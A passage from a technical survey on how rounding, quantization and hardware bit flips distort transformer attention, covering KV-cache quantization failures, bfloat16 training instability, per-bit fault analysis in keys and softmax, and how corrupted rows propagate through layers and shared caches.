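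A limit on the average distortion of the attention weights that is safe for one model, or for one kind of error, may be too loose for another. Across 56 different changes to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average distortion closely followed the damage. In a stricter test on ten models, the researchers multiplied all logits by a factor below 1 to flatten attention, or above 1 to sharpen it, and chose the factors so that both changes distorted the weights equally on average. Flattening did more damage in seven models and less in two, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-72B, with no clear difference in the tenth. The two changes were matched only on average distortion, so they may have affected different heads and layers.

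These results make it unlikely that ordinary 16-bit rounding of the logits noticeably harms a trained model. They are weaker evidence about other errors of the same size. Rounding to a grid can make two keys' logits equal but can't reverse their order, whereas errors that enter through the keys can. The generated text can also change even when perplexity is low. With weights rounded to powers of two, the most likely next token typically changed at about 4% of positions, so many longer answers would count as corrupted by Chai and colleagues' one-token measure.

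*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why the gaps between logits matter. It constructs transformers that can carry out any computation up to a chosen length. The logits of the relevant keys are well above the others, so rounding can't change which keys get the most weight. Rounding activations and attention weights to bfloat16 is therefore harmless for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. In earlier constructions, the gaps shrink as the text grows, and the same kind of rounding can make the transformers fail on short texts even with 32 bits. The result is evidence that low precision can suffice, but trained models may not have such clear gaps.

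### Why 4-bit keys broke Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen2.5-7B is the most extreme exception to this tolerance. When Yang mixed 16, 8 and 4 bits without regard to which tokens mattered most, the model's perplexity rose from 7.04 to 535.6, an increase of 7,507%. Under the same policy, perplexity rose by 2.7% in Mistral-7B and 2.3% in Gemma-2-9B. With 8 bits for every token, Qwen's perplexity rose by only 2%.

Yang blames concentrated attention, but others point to outliers, a few components of Qwen's keys that are far larger than the rest. According to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026), the largest key values in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B are more than 250 times the median, whereas Mistral's peaks stay at about 10 or below. Simple 4-bit storage gave Qwen a perplexity of 18,079. The paper's method, which stores outliers separately, reduced this to 9.69 with an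 average of 4.42 bits. *AXELRAM* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two other models. In Qwen2.5-3B, which became unstable with a compressed cache, the average key length is 172 in the first layer and 22 in the other layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, which remained stable, the first layer's average is only about 1.5 times that of the other layers.

An outlier in a key increases the rounding error of the other components because they all share one scale. Four bits can represent 16 levels, and a common method spaces them evenly between the key's smallest and largest components. If one component is 250 and the other 127 lie between −1 and 1, the levels are about 17 apart. All 127 small components then round to the same level, so the stored key loses most of what distinguished it from other keys.

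One way to tell the two explanations apart is to change only how a model's keys are rounded. Zhang (2026) did this in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 mathematics problems. The values had 4 bits in every row of the table except the first.

| Storage of the keys | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 75.0% |
| 4 bits, one scale per token | 0% |
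| 4 bits, one scale per token, after SmoothAttention | 0% |
| The same, but with the first layer's cache in 16 bits | 71.0% |
| 4 bits, with a scale for each component over 128 tokens (KIVI) | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, with Zhang's combination of remedies | 73.5% |

SmoothAttention shrinks large key components and enlarges the matching query components to compensate. It helped only when Zhang also kept the first layer in 16 bits. KIVI gives each component its own scale, so an outlier no longer affects the rounding of its neighbours. With 4-bit keys in every layer, KIVI prevented the collapse. Concentrated attention cannot by itself explain these differences, because the undisturbed model has the same attention pattern in all six rows, but it may still make the model more sensitive to the remaining logit errors.

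Zhang traces the large average key in the first layer to a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds to every key. In exact arithmetic, softmax removes nearly all of the bias's effect. A little remains because the model rotates each key according to its position in the text, but the components that carry most of the bias rotate very slowly. The bias still causes trouble in rounding because it stretches the scale that all components of a key share. Zhang therefore combines several remedies, including subtracting the average key before rounding and keeping the first layer in 16 bits.

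The failure can also occur with 8 bits. In the program llama.cpp, a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 72.5% of the problems with 16-bit keys and 0.5% with 8-bit floating-point (FP8) keys. Using 16-bit keys in the first layer alone restored the score to 72.5%. Yang found that 8 bits were nearly harmless to Qwen2.5-7B, but he used integers. An 8-bit integer scale with a range of 250 has steps of about 1, whereas FP8 numbers near 250 are 16 apart. He and colleagues found the same difference in their video model, where the attention error was 12.6% with FP8 queries and keys and about 1% with 8-bit integers.

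Outliers therefore explain the collapse better than concentrated attention does, but some evidence doesn't fully fit this explanation. An earlier study, KVTuner, reported that 4-bit KIVI did collapse on the same Qwen model, and Zhang could not determine which difference between the experiments was responsible. First-layer statistics computed from the model's weights also don't predict which models in the Qwen2 family will fail. Each result in the table comes from one run, which is enough to distinguish 0% from 72% but not to rank the successful methods.

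Perplexity can hide losses even without a collapse. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests of whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. Its performance began to slip with an 8-bit cache, although the cache was only slightly distorted. With 7 bits, it failed on roughly 56% of the prompts that it had passed with 16. Losses can also be larger on long texts. Zhang's 4-bit method barely lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on ordinary tasks, but when the model had to find items in texts of 120,000 tokens, its score fell from 44% to 29%.

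### When rounding errors add up during training

These errors all occur in trained models. During training, errors also enter the parameter updates, where they can accumulate over thousands of steps. For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained in bfloat16 with FlashAttention would learn normally for several thousand steps and then suddenly fail, with the loss shooting up. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) reproduced the failure and traced it to the rounding of a single sum, which leads to the failure in five stages.

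1. In stable softmax, the key with the largest logit has an exponential of exactly 1. If another key's logit is equal to the largest or within about 0.002 of it, its exponential also rounds to exactly 1 in bfloat16.
2. The kernel multiplies the exponentials by the values and adds up the products. A factor of 1 leaves a value unchanged. In one component that the researchers examined, most values were negative, and adding two of similar size can produce a sum with one fraction bit too many for bfloat16. If that bit is 1, the sum of the two lies exactly halfway between two bfloat16 numbers. Small contributions from other keys push it just past the halfway point, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one example, −4.704 became −4.719. Rounding in the other direction also occurs, but those errors are smaller.
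3. The attention output is therefore slightly too negative in that component. To compute the parameter updates, training multiplies each component of the output by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and adds up the results for each token. In the affected components the gradient tends to be negative too, so this sum comes out too large.
4. The error in the sum passes into the gradient of the matrix that produces the queries. Each token contributes its own error multiplied by a matrix, and these matrices are very similar across tokens and training steps. Errors with the same sign therefore accumulate in the same direction.
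5. The query matrix grows abnormally large, the numbers inside the model grow with it, and the loss explodes.

Qiu and Yao found this chain by replacing one part of the computation at a time. Processing the keys all at once instead of in blocks made no difference. Any one of three other changes prevented the failure: using ordinary attention in the second layer alone, using more precise outputs for six of that layer's twelve heads, or computing only the product of the exponentials and the values in float32.

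The repair changes only the number that stable softmax subtracts from the row. When several logits share the maximum, the kernel subtracts a larger number, for example twice the maximum if it is positive. All the exponentials are then below 1, their products with the values have more varied fraction bits, and the rounding errors are no longer biased in one direction. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion.

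A random hardware fault may be enormous, but it usually changes one number once. Here each error was tiny, about 0.3% of the sum in the example, but the errors did damage because they repeated in the same direction. A million errors of equal size typically add up to about a thousand times one error if their signs are random, but to a million times one error if their signs are the same. Checking one attention step against a rounding-error bound, such as Baek's, would not reveal this build-up, because every step stays within normal limits.

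The cause also differs from that of the errors at ByteDance, which could recur but came from particular defective GPUs. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on two types of Nvidia GPU and on Huawei's Ascend 910B, all of which were rounding correctly, so replacing the hardware would not have helped. They examined only GPT-2 models, and it is still unknown whether the same mechanism causes failures in larger models or in 8-bit training.

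## Finding the bit flips that let one key dominate

Most bit flips in a key barely change its logits, but a few let the key dominate a row. Which bits are dangerous depends on the number's current value as well as its format. The following procedure finds them for one component of a key:

1. Flip one of the component's bits and work out the new number.
2. Multiply the change by the matching component of the query and divide by √D. The result is the logit error d.
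3. Compare d with the domination threshold, ln((1 − p)/p), which is 6.9 for one of 1,000 equally weighted keys.
4. Repeat for every other bit.

### Every bit of one key component

Suppose a head has D = 64, and a key component of 0.75 is multiplied by a query component of 0.5. Since √D is 8, the logit changes by one-sixteenth of any change in the key component. Float16 stores 0.75 as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The format's exponent offset is 15, so the exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11110, or 30, so the component becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁵ = 49,152 and the logit rises by about 3,072.

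| Bit flipped | New key component | Logit error d | Factor on the key's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | −0.094 | 0.91 |
| Exponent, top bit | 49,152 | +3,072 | about 10¹³³⁴ |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.0029 | −0.047 | 0.95 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.047 | −0.044 | 0.96 |
| Exponent, fourth bit | 0.1875 | −0.035 | 0.97 |
| Exponent, lowest bit | 1.5 | +0.047 | 1.05 |
| Fraction, top bit | 0.5 | −0.016 | 0.98 |
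| Fraction, second bit | 0.875 | +0.008 | 1.01 |
| Fraction, lowest bit | 0.7505 | +0.00003 | 1.00003 |

Only flipping the top exponent bit produces an error above the threshold. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the component, and the three bits in between are already 1, so flipping any of them makes the component smaller. The query component would have to be about 74 for the doubling to let the key dominate 1,000 equal keys.

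Every float16 number below 2 in absolute value has a top exponent bit of 0, and flipping that bit is the only single flip that can raise the number to 2 or more. The flip multiplies nearly all numbers below 1 by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so it would have let the key dominate even if the original key component had been as small as 0.0017.

### Other values and bfloat16

The same flip has very different effects on larger numbers. The table shows the effect of flipping the top exponent bit in four key components, again with a query component of 0.5.

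| Key component | After the flip in float16 | After the flip in bfloat16 | Effect in plain stable softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49,152 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | The key dominates |
| 1.0 | INF | INF | The row becomes NaN |
| 1.5 | NaN | NaN | The row becomes NaN |
| 3.0 | 0.00003 | 6 × 10⁻³⁹ | The logit falls by 0.19 |

In float16, 1.0 and 1.5 both have the exponent field 01111, so flipping its top bit makes it all ones. The result is INF for 1.0, whose fraction is zero, and NaN for every other number between 1 and 2. An infinite key component gives an infinite logit, which is also the row's maximum. Stable softmax subtracts that maximum from each logit, so it computes INF − INF, which is NaN, and the sum of the exponentials becomes NaN too.

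The flip changes the exponent field of 3.0 from 10000 to all zeros. An all-zero field marks a subnormal number, whose value is fraction × 2^(1 − offset), without the usual 1 added to the fraction. Here that is 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00003. Anyone automating these calculations should be careful with the conversion formula in *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (Cococcioni, Pagani and Rossi, 2025). It divides the fraction field by 2^M − 1, where M is the number of fraction bits, whereas standard floating-point formats divide by 2^M, so 0.75 comes out as 0.7502.

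For 3.0 in float16, the dangerous bit is the second exponent bit. Flipping it multiplies the number by 256, to 768, and raises the logit by 48. In bfloat16, which has three more exponent bits, any one of four bit flips lets the same key dominate 1,000 equal keys. Flipping the second, third, fourth or fifth exponent bit turns 3.0 into 5.5 × 10¹⁹, 1.3 × 10¹⁰, 196,608 or 768, respectively. This fits the measurements in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), where bfloat16 was the most vulnerable of the formats tested and the top exponent bit was the most harmful in float16.

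Bfloat16 faults are also more likely to end in NaN. After the flip from 0.75 to 2.6 × 10³⁸, any query component above about 1.33 makes the product exceed the largest float32 number, so the logit becomes INF and the row becomes NaN.

### Upward and downward errors

When the float16 flip raises a key's logit by 3,072, all the other exponentials in the row round to zero. The key then has a weight of exactly 1, and the head outputs that key's value vector, however irrelevant the token was.

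If the query component is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the same fault lowers the logit by 3,072 and the key's weight becomes zero. As with any negative logit error, the damage is serious only if the key already held much of the weight. If its weight was 0.95, the other keys' weights grow twentyfold, and the head's output becomes an average of tokens that together had held only 5% of the weight.

The size of the query component hardly matters, because with a key component of 49,152, a query component of just 0.0011 reaches the threshold for 1,000 equal keys. So in almost every row, the faulty key either dominates or vanishes, depending on the sign of the query component.

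In many models, the sign can change from one token to the next because the model rotates pairs of query components by an angle that grows with the token's position. The fastest pairs turn by about one radian per token, so a faulty component in such a pair can make the key dominate for a few tokens, get almost no attention for the next few, and then dominate again.

### Where in attention the fault strikes

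The number of rows at risk depends on whether the fault hits a logit, a query, a key or a value.

| Faulty number | Logits that change | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | One | Its key gains or loses weight in one row |
| One query component | All those in one row | The row may go to the key with the largest or smallest matching component |
| One key component | One in every row that uses the key | The key can dominate some rows and vanish from others |
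| One value component | None | The weights stay correct, but one component of the output is wrong |

A bit flip in a logit changes the softmax input directly, whereas an error in a key is first multiplied by a query component, which may be small, and divided by √D. Flipping a bit that would be harmless in a key can therefore matter in a logit. Flipping the top fraction bit of a logit of 20 changes it to 28, which multiplies that key's odds by about 3,000. Flipping the sign bit of a logit of −10 changes it to +10, an error of 20. But the damage is limited to one row of one head.

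A query fault changes every logit in its row by an amount proportional to the matching component of each key. If a query component of 0.5 becomes 32,768, two keys whose matching components differ by 0.01 end up with logits about 41 apart. The key with the largest component in that position then gets nearly all the attention weight in the row, or the key with the smallest does if the faulty query component is negative. The fault would have no effect if all the keys had the same component in that position, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

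A key fault affects one column of the table of logits, or one column per head in models where several heads share their keys. It can also affect other users. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, keeps a single copy of that text's keys and values. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, point out that the program does not check whether this copy is still intact. Error-correcting memory would repair a single flipped bit, but it is often switched off by default on GPUs with GDDR memory, the type common in graphics cards.

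Yamamoto and Matsuura injected their faults into values rather than keys because a wrong value reaches the attention output directly. If a value component is off by Δv and its key has attention weight p, that component of the output is off by p·Δv. Softmax neither amplifies nor bounds this error. A key fault can at most replace the output with another token's value, but if a value component jumps from 0.75 to 49,152, the output is off by 49 even when the key's weight is only 0.001.

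Small faults in cached values can matter too. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped either the sign or the top fraction bit of a cached value and looked at the answers that changed. About 60% of the changed answers to trivia questions went from correct to wrong, compared with about 2% for programming problems.

In *ATTNChecker*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) traced extreme faults through four small language models during training. They changed one number at a time in the queries, keys, values or logits. They either set it to INF or NaN, or flipped its most significant bit to make it near-INF. The table shows how often the training loss became NaN, with the range across the four models.

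| Faulty number | Set to INF | Made near-INF |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 92–100% | 10–54% |
| Key | 86–100% | 14–50% |
| Value | 100% | 1–6% |
| Logit | 55–100% | 0.2–11% |

An infinite query component turned one row of attention weights into NaN, while an infinite key component spread NaN across several rows. Rows where the key's logit is −INF should not become NaN, because the exponential of −INF is zero. An infinite component in a value vector can corrupt even the rows that give its token zero weight, because zero times INF is NaN.

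Infinite logits made the loss NaN least often in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, probably because these models mask the logits of later tokens, which make up nearly half of the table, and the mask overwrites many of the faults. BERT and RoBERTa have no such mask, and an infinite logit always made their loss NaN.

Near-INF faults were most harmful in queries and keys, where further multiplication can overflow them to INF. A single huge but finite logit gives its key all the weight without producing a NaN. These rates count only NaN losses, so they miss rows in which the wrong key dominates and training continues.

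### A wrong row maximum

Faults can also occur inside softmax. Dai and colleagues consider a single fault in one of three values: the row maximum, an exponential or the sum. They conclude that a wrong maximum does no harm because it cancels.

This is true in exact arithmetic, and kernel designers rely on it. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) saves time by keeping an outdated maximum until a new logit would make the exponentials more than 256 times too large, so the maximum can be too low by up to 5.5. The FlashAttention-3 code (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) lowers the maximum by the same amount when it uses 8-bit numbers, to make better use of their range.

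The cancellation fails when the exponentials fall outside the number format's range. Float32 overflows just above exp(88.7), so a maximum that is too low by about 89 makes the largest exponential INF and its weight NaN. If the maximum is too high by about 104, every exponential rounds to zero, and softmax divides zero by zero. The weights become inaccurate shortly before that point. Two keys with logits 1 apart should have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but if the maximum is too high by 103, float32 rounds the smaller exponential to zero and the weights become 1 and 0.

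Suppose the correct maximum is 20, stored in float32, and one of its 32 bits flips. For 27 of the bits, the error cancels in the normalization. The other five are exponent bits that raise the maximum to 320 or more, which makes every exponential in the row underflow to zero.

Dai and colleagues' own kernel is more fragile because it passes the exponentials to the second matrix product in float16, which overflows if the maximum is too low by only 11.1. Three more flips therefore cause an overflow, by lowering the maximum from 20 to 5, 0 or −20. If the maximum is too high by about 17.3, the float16 exponentials are all zero. If the kernel keeps the sum in float32, it is still positive, so the output is a vector of zeros.

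Overflow from a maximum that is too low can happen on real data without any hardware fault. Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo (2026), in *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention*, describe kernels that take the maximum from the first block of keys and raise it only if a check finds much larger logits later. When they switched the check off for the five attention steps of a video generator where it had intervened most often, all the kernels produced NaN. On average, the check intervened in only 0.063% of blocks.

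If the sum is zero or NaN, the FlashAttention-3 code multiplies the output by zero instead of dividing by the sum. A maximum that is far too high therefore gives an output of all zeros rather than the NaN that zero divided by zero would produce, and a check for INF or NaN would miss it.

Shifting every score in a row by the same amount cancels out in softmax, but it can still change how the exponentials round in bfloat16. Qiu and Yao use this effect to fix unstable training. Their shift depends on the row's maximum because a fixed shift would make the exponentials round in the same direction every time, and training would become unstable again.

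The subtraction can also fail when the maximum is correct but a faulty logit is enormous. Some fused kernels use an instruction that multiplies and subtracts with a single rounding at the end. As *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) explains, such a kernel rounds the scaled maximum beforehand but not the scaled logit, so the difference may not be exactly zero even for the largest logit. The difference is tiny for ordinary logits. After the bfloat16 flip from 0.75 to 2.6 × 10³⁸, the logit is 1.6 × 10³⁷ and the difference is about 6 × 10²⁹. The exponential is INF instead of 1, and the row becomes NaN. In plain stable softmax, the key would have dominated the row instead.

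### A wrong running maximum

In a fused kernel, even a small error in the maximum no longer cancels if it arises between two blocks.

In the earlier example, the logits are 1 and 0 in the first block and 2 in the second. After the first block, the kernel holds a maximum of 1 and a sum of 1.368. If a fault then changes the maximum to 4, the second block contains nothing larger, so the kernel leaves the old totals unchanged and adds exp(2 − 4) = 0.135 for the third key.

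| Stored maximum after the first block | Weight of key 1 | Weight of key 2 | Weight of key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| 4 (too high by 3) | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| −2 (too low by 3) | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.976 |

The error of +3 multiplies the weights of both earlier keys by exp(3), or about 20, relative to the third key. The first key now dominates, although its own logit and exponential were correct.

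If the stored maximum jumps by thousands, the exponentials of all later keys round to zero, and the row's output depends only on the blocks before the fault. If it drops by thousands, the next rescaling multiplies the earlier totals by zero, and the output depends only on the later blocks. A fault halfway through a long text can remove half of the text's contribution to the row's output. The output is still a weighted average of real values, so no INF or NaN reveals the error.

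The kernel rescales the sum and the output total in separate multiplications, so a fault can also affect just one of them. The weights then no longer sum to one. Suppose the three values are 10, 20 and 30, and the kernel rescales the sum but not the output total. The result is 31.5, larger than any of the values.

### A wrong exponential

If a fault multiplies a key's exponential by f, and the kernel uses the wrong value in both the sum and the output, the effect is the same as a logit error of ln f. The same proportional change does less damage in an exponential than in a logit. Doubling the exponential doubles the key's odds, while doubling a logit of 10 multiplies them by 22,026.

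The top exponent bit is again the most dangerous. No exponential exceeds 1 in stable softmax, so this bit is always 0. Except for the very smallest exponentials, flipping it in float32 multiplies any exponential below 1 by 2¹²⁸, which is equivalent to a logit error of 88.7. An exponential of exactly 1, which belongs to the key with the largest logit, becomes INF. Flipping any other bit leaves the exponential below 2. The key with the largest logit still contributes 1 to the sum, so such a flip can't give any other key more than two-thirds of the weight.

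*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* describes kernels that sum the float32 exponentials but multiply the values by a bfloat16 copy. A fault in the copy never reaches the sum, so softmax doesn't limit the resulting error. Dai and colleagues assume instead that a wrong exponential enters both the sum and the output.

In the example with values 10, 20 and 30, suppose the copy is in float16 and a flip in the top exponent bit of the second key's exponential raises it from 0.135 to about 8,870. If the sum included the same error, the output would be about 20, the second key's value, but with the correct sum of 1.503 it is about 118,000.

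### A wrong sum

A wrong sum scales every weight in the row by the same factor. Dai and colleagues argue that attention still concentrates on the right keys, so it is enough to check that the sum lies within a plausible range.

A fault in the softmax sum preserves the order of the keys but changes the size of the output. In a row of 1,000 keys, the correct sum can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, depending on how concentrated the attention is. If a fault changes the sum from 1.5 to 900, the wrong sum can still pass the range check, even though the output shrinks to one six-hundredth of its correct size.

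A flip in the sum's top exponent bit has more extreme effects. A sum of 1.5 becomes NaN, which the FlashAttention-3 code turns into an output of zeros. A sum of 5 shrinks by a factor of 2¹²⁸, and the output grows by the same factor.

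## Tracing a corrupted attention row to the model's output

A wrong logit can affect the rest of the model only through the output of its attention head. If the logit is finite, that output is still a weighted average of the head's value vectors, however large the error. A logit of INF instead produces NaN, which can reach every later token by the next layer.

### The limit on a head's output

By the earlier formula, a logit error that changes a key's weight from p to p′ moves the head's output by (p′ − p)(v − u), where v is that key's value vector and u is the weighted average of the other value vectors. Since u stays the same, the output moves along the straight line between u and v, going no further than v if the error raises the logit and no further than u if it lowers it. If the key is one of 1,000 with equal weights, an upward error of 30 gives it practically all the weight, so an error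 of 3,072 does no more damage to that row.

A faulty query can change all the logits in a row and push the output off this line. But the weights still lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so the output stays within the convex hull of the value vectors. *HodgePhaseNet* (2026) contains a one-line proof that, with finite logits, the output can't be longer than the longest value vector. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes staying within the hull as interpolation between the values without extrapolation. This restriction is a safeguard against hardware faults, but *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) treats it as a handicap because it limits what a head can compute, and reports that models without it were less sensitive to their training settings.

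The limit holds only if softmax works correctly and the value vectors are intact, because attention scales an error in a value vector by the key's weight but does not bound it. An error in a feed-forward block's output is worse, because the block adds its output to the token's vector without weighting it.

### From the head to the next layer

The output projection matrix then combines the head's output with those of the other heads, and the result is added to the residual stream. This addition and the normalisation that follows affect the error from a wrong logit differently from the error from a wrong feed-forward output, as a small example shows.

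In this example, an attention head has three keys with logits 1, 0 and 2 and value vectors (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Softmax gives the keys weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, so the head's output is (0.91, 0.85). If a fault adds 3,072 to the second logit, the output becomes (0, 2), the second value vector. The token's vector before attention is (3, −2, 1, 4), and the output projection places the head's output in the first two positions. The normalisation step divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared component).

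| Fault | Token's vector | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.91, −1.15, 1, 4) | (1.35, −0.40, 0.34, 1.38) |
| Second logit too high by 3,072 | (3, 0, 1, 4) | (1.18, 0, 0.39, 1.57) |
| Third component of a feed-forward output too high by 49,152 | (3.91, −1.15, 49,153, 4) | (0.0002, −0.00005, 2, 0.0002) |

The wrong logit noticeably changes the vector, but most of its content survives. Real layers have more heads, often dozens, so one corrupted row usually changes a smaller share of the token's vector than it does here. After the feed-forward error, normalisation brings the vector back to its standard size, which shrinks every correct component almost to zero, so the next layer receives practically no information about the token.

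This may explain a pattern reported in *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026). The output projection and the down projection (the last matrix of the feed-forward block), whose outputs go into a normalisation step, were much less resilient to injected errors than the matrices that compute queries, keys and values. Even a few large errors in the output or down projection could severely degrade performance, whereas the query, key and value matrices tolerated both occasional large errors and frequent small ones.

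*Not All Errors Are Equal* also identifies the down projection as the most error-prone part of the last layer, but offers a different explanation: the down projection shortens its input vector, which concentrates errors, while the matrices before it spread errors over more components. Shortening can't be the whole explanation, since the output projection is sensitive too and usually leaves the vector's length unchanged. The down and output projections both add their results directly to the token's vector, with no softmax in between to limit the size of an error.

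### How NaN spreads

The limit on a head's output fails when a logit becomes +INF, because all the weights in the row then become NaN. In a language model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the damage spreads as follows:

1. Every component of the head's output is NaN, because each one is a sum that contains the NaN weights.
2. The output projection mixes the components of all the heads. After the residual addition, the token's entire vector is NaN.
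3. In the next layer, the token's query, key and value are NaN as well. Every later token computes a logit with this key, gets NaN, and loses its own row in the same way.
4. Earlier tokens remain correct because they never attend to the faulty one.

A low attention weight, even a weight of zero, does not stop a NaN from spreading, because zero times NaN is NaN. In a model such as BERT, where every token attends to every other, the third step spreads the NaN to every token in the text.

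Liang and colleagues traced these patterns in fault-injection experiments on four models, which they trained to recognise whether two sentences are paraphrases. They tested about 5,000 positions per matrix, a tenth of its elements. The table shows which numbers an INF fault corrupted at each later stage. Rows correspond to tokens, and "block" means the errors covered multiple rows and columns.

| Faulty number | Logits | Attention weights | Head output | After the output projection |
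|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One row | One row | One row | One row |
| Key | One column | Block | Block | Block |
| Value | None | None | One column | Block |
| Logit | One number | One row | One row | One row |
| Head output | None | None | One number | One row |

Softmax turns a column of bad logits into a block of bad attention weights, because every weight in a row depends on the sum of that row's exponentials. A faulty value makes the same component of the head's output wrong for many tokens. That error spreads one step later than a logit error, when the output projection mixes the component into all the others.

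A NaN in a key always made the loss NaN in the two GPT models, but an INF did so in only 87% of trials with GPT-2 and 86% with GPT-Neo. In the remaining trials, the component multiplied by the INF may have been negative in every query that used the key, which would make all of the key's logits −INF and therefore harmless.

Masking later tokens is probably the main reason an infinite logit made the loss NaN in only 57% of trials with GPT-2 and 55% with GPT-Neo. If 5,000 positions were a tenth of the table, a model with 12 heads had about 64 × 64 logits per head. The mask would leave 50.8% of these in use, and a fault in any other logit would have no effect.

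But the measured rates are four to six percentage points higher, and the standard error for 5,000 trials is only about 0.7 points, so something else must contribute. The explanation also works only if the mask overwrites the hidden logits. Some programs instead add a large negative number to them, which leaves INF unchanged. Still, NaN faults in the logits gave the same rate, 54.7%, in both GPT models. This supports masking as the main cause, since the rates should match if the outcome depends almost entirely on the fault's position.

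### Damage that hardly shows in the loss

A row in which the wrong key dominates can do harm without making the loss NaN. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in two language models with about 130 million parameters. At 1% of the steps in a stretch of 800 to 950 training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers in one layer. They injected the faults into one part of the layer at a time and recorded the largest increase in the loss at any step and the difference from a clean run at the end.

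Faults in values, normalisation steps and feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate jumps in the loss, but later updates gradually repaired most of the damage. Faults in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Xia and colleagues conclude that softmax and the residual addition hide the error while the wrong attention pattern continues to influence the parameter updates. The errors are hard to see partly because a head's output is limited. A monitor that looks for abnormally large vectors would miss a corrupted row, since the head still returns a value vector of normal size.

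The experiment is strong evidence that the immediate change in the loss predicts lasting damage poorly, but it is weaker evidence about individual faults, because a single bit flip would corrupt far fewer rows than 100,000 damaged numbers. The lasting effects may also be small in absolute terms, because Xia and colleagues report them relative to the variation between clean runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005.

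Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into one kernel at a time during the first 1,000 training steps and found that most faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, did little lasting damage. Flipping the top bit produced NaN in almost every kernel, but almost only faults in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, measurably changed the final evaluation loss. Faults in only one forward kernel, apparently the one that computes the attention logits, led to extreme logits.

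This may be compatible with the high NaN rates that Liang and colleagues measured, because they checked whether a fault made the training loss NaN, while Altenbernd and colleagues evaluated the model at the end of the 1,000 steps. A run can survive a NaN if the training program discards the affected update, although it is unclear whether that happened here.

### Through the remaining layers

Each later layer adds new information to the token's vector, much of it from tokens not affected by the fault. If the error stays the same size, it becomes a smaller part of the total. But later layers also compute queries, keys and values from the corrupted vector, which can change their attention weights too. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the amount of corruption.

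*Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that, with a single bit flip per run, models coped well with faults in early and middle layers and slightly worse with faults in the last three or four. The difference was about one to two percentage points of accuracy in the example given. According to the paper, the non-linear functions and residual additions in later layers absorb errors from earlier ones, so errors in the final layers have little chance of being absorbed. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* describes the opposite trend, with earlier layers more vulnerable, though it calls the layers broadly comparable. Its experiments varied both the frequency and the size of errors, so later layers may have had too many errors to absorb.

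After the last layer, the model turns the token's vector into output logits. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the text changes only if the error changes which token has the highest logit. A small error can do this when the top two tokens are nearly tied, but even a badly wrong attention row can have no visible effect if one logit is far above the rest.

### Later tokens and the KV cache

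A transient fault in one logit lasts for only one computation, but its effects can persist in the KV cache. Suppose the fault strikes layer 5 of a 32-layer model. The token's keys and values in the first five layers are correct, because each layer computes them before it applies attention. In the remaining 27 layers, the model computes them from the altered vector and caches the results, which every later token attends to. A fault in the last layer doesn't change the cache, so it can affect later tokens only by changing the next token the model picks.

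If that word changes, the model continues from a different text even when all later arithmetic is correct. Some words matter far more than others. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports a test on a mathematics problem with 100 faults at every fourth token. Faults at most positions had almost no effect on the answer, but faults at two positions lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The paper suggests that such critical tokens are often numbers needed for a later calculation.

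Yamamoto and Matsuura also measured how often a flipped bit in a shared cached value changes the text at all. Flipping the top fraction bit changed 64% of the previously correct answers on a multiple-choice reasoning test, 13% on programming problems and 0.5% on trivia questions. Longer answers have more places where two candidate words can be nearly tied, and after the first changed word the rest of the answer can differ completely.

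Many of these changes reflect near-ties more than hardware faults. Yamamoto and Matsuura changed only which requests the program processed together, which slightly alters the rounding. This changed 11% of the programming answers but made none of them wrong.

A corrupted entry in a full cache block remains until the serving program evicts the block to make room, because the program never rewrites full blocks. In their earlier experiments, Yamamoto and Matsuura followed 100 requests after each flip, 24,000 in total, and saw no decline in the number of altered answers.

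The error can also spread within the cache. When a new request arrives, the model attends to the corrupted block while processing the user's text, so the keys and values it stores for that text also reflect the error. Repairing the original bit later would not correct them. In some of Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, the model had cached the user's text before the bit flipped, and fewer answers changed.

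### When a whole layer of keys is wrong

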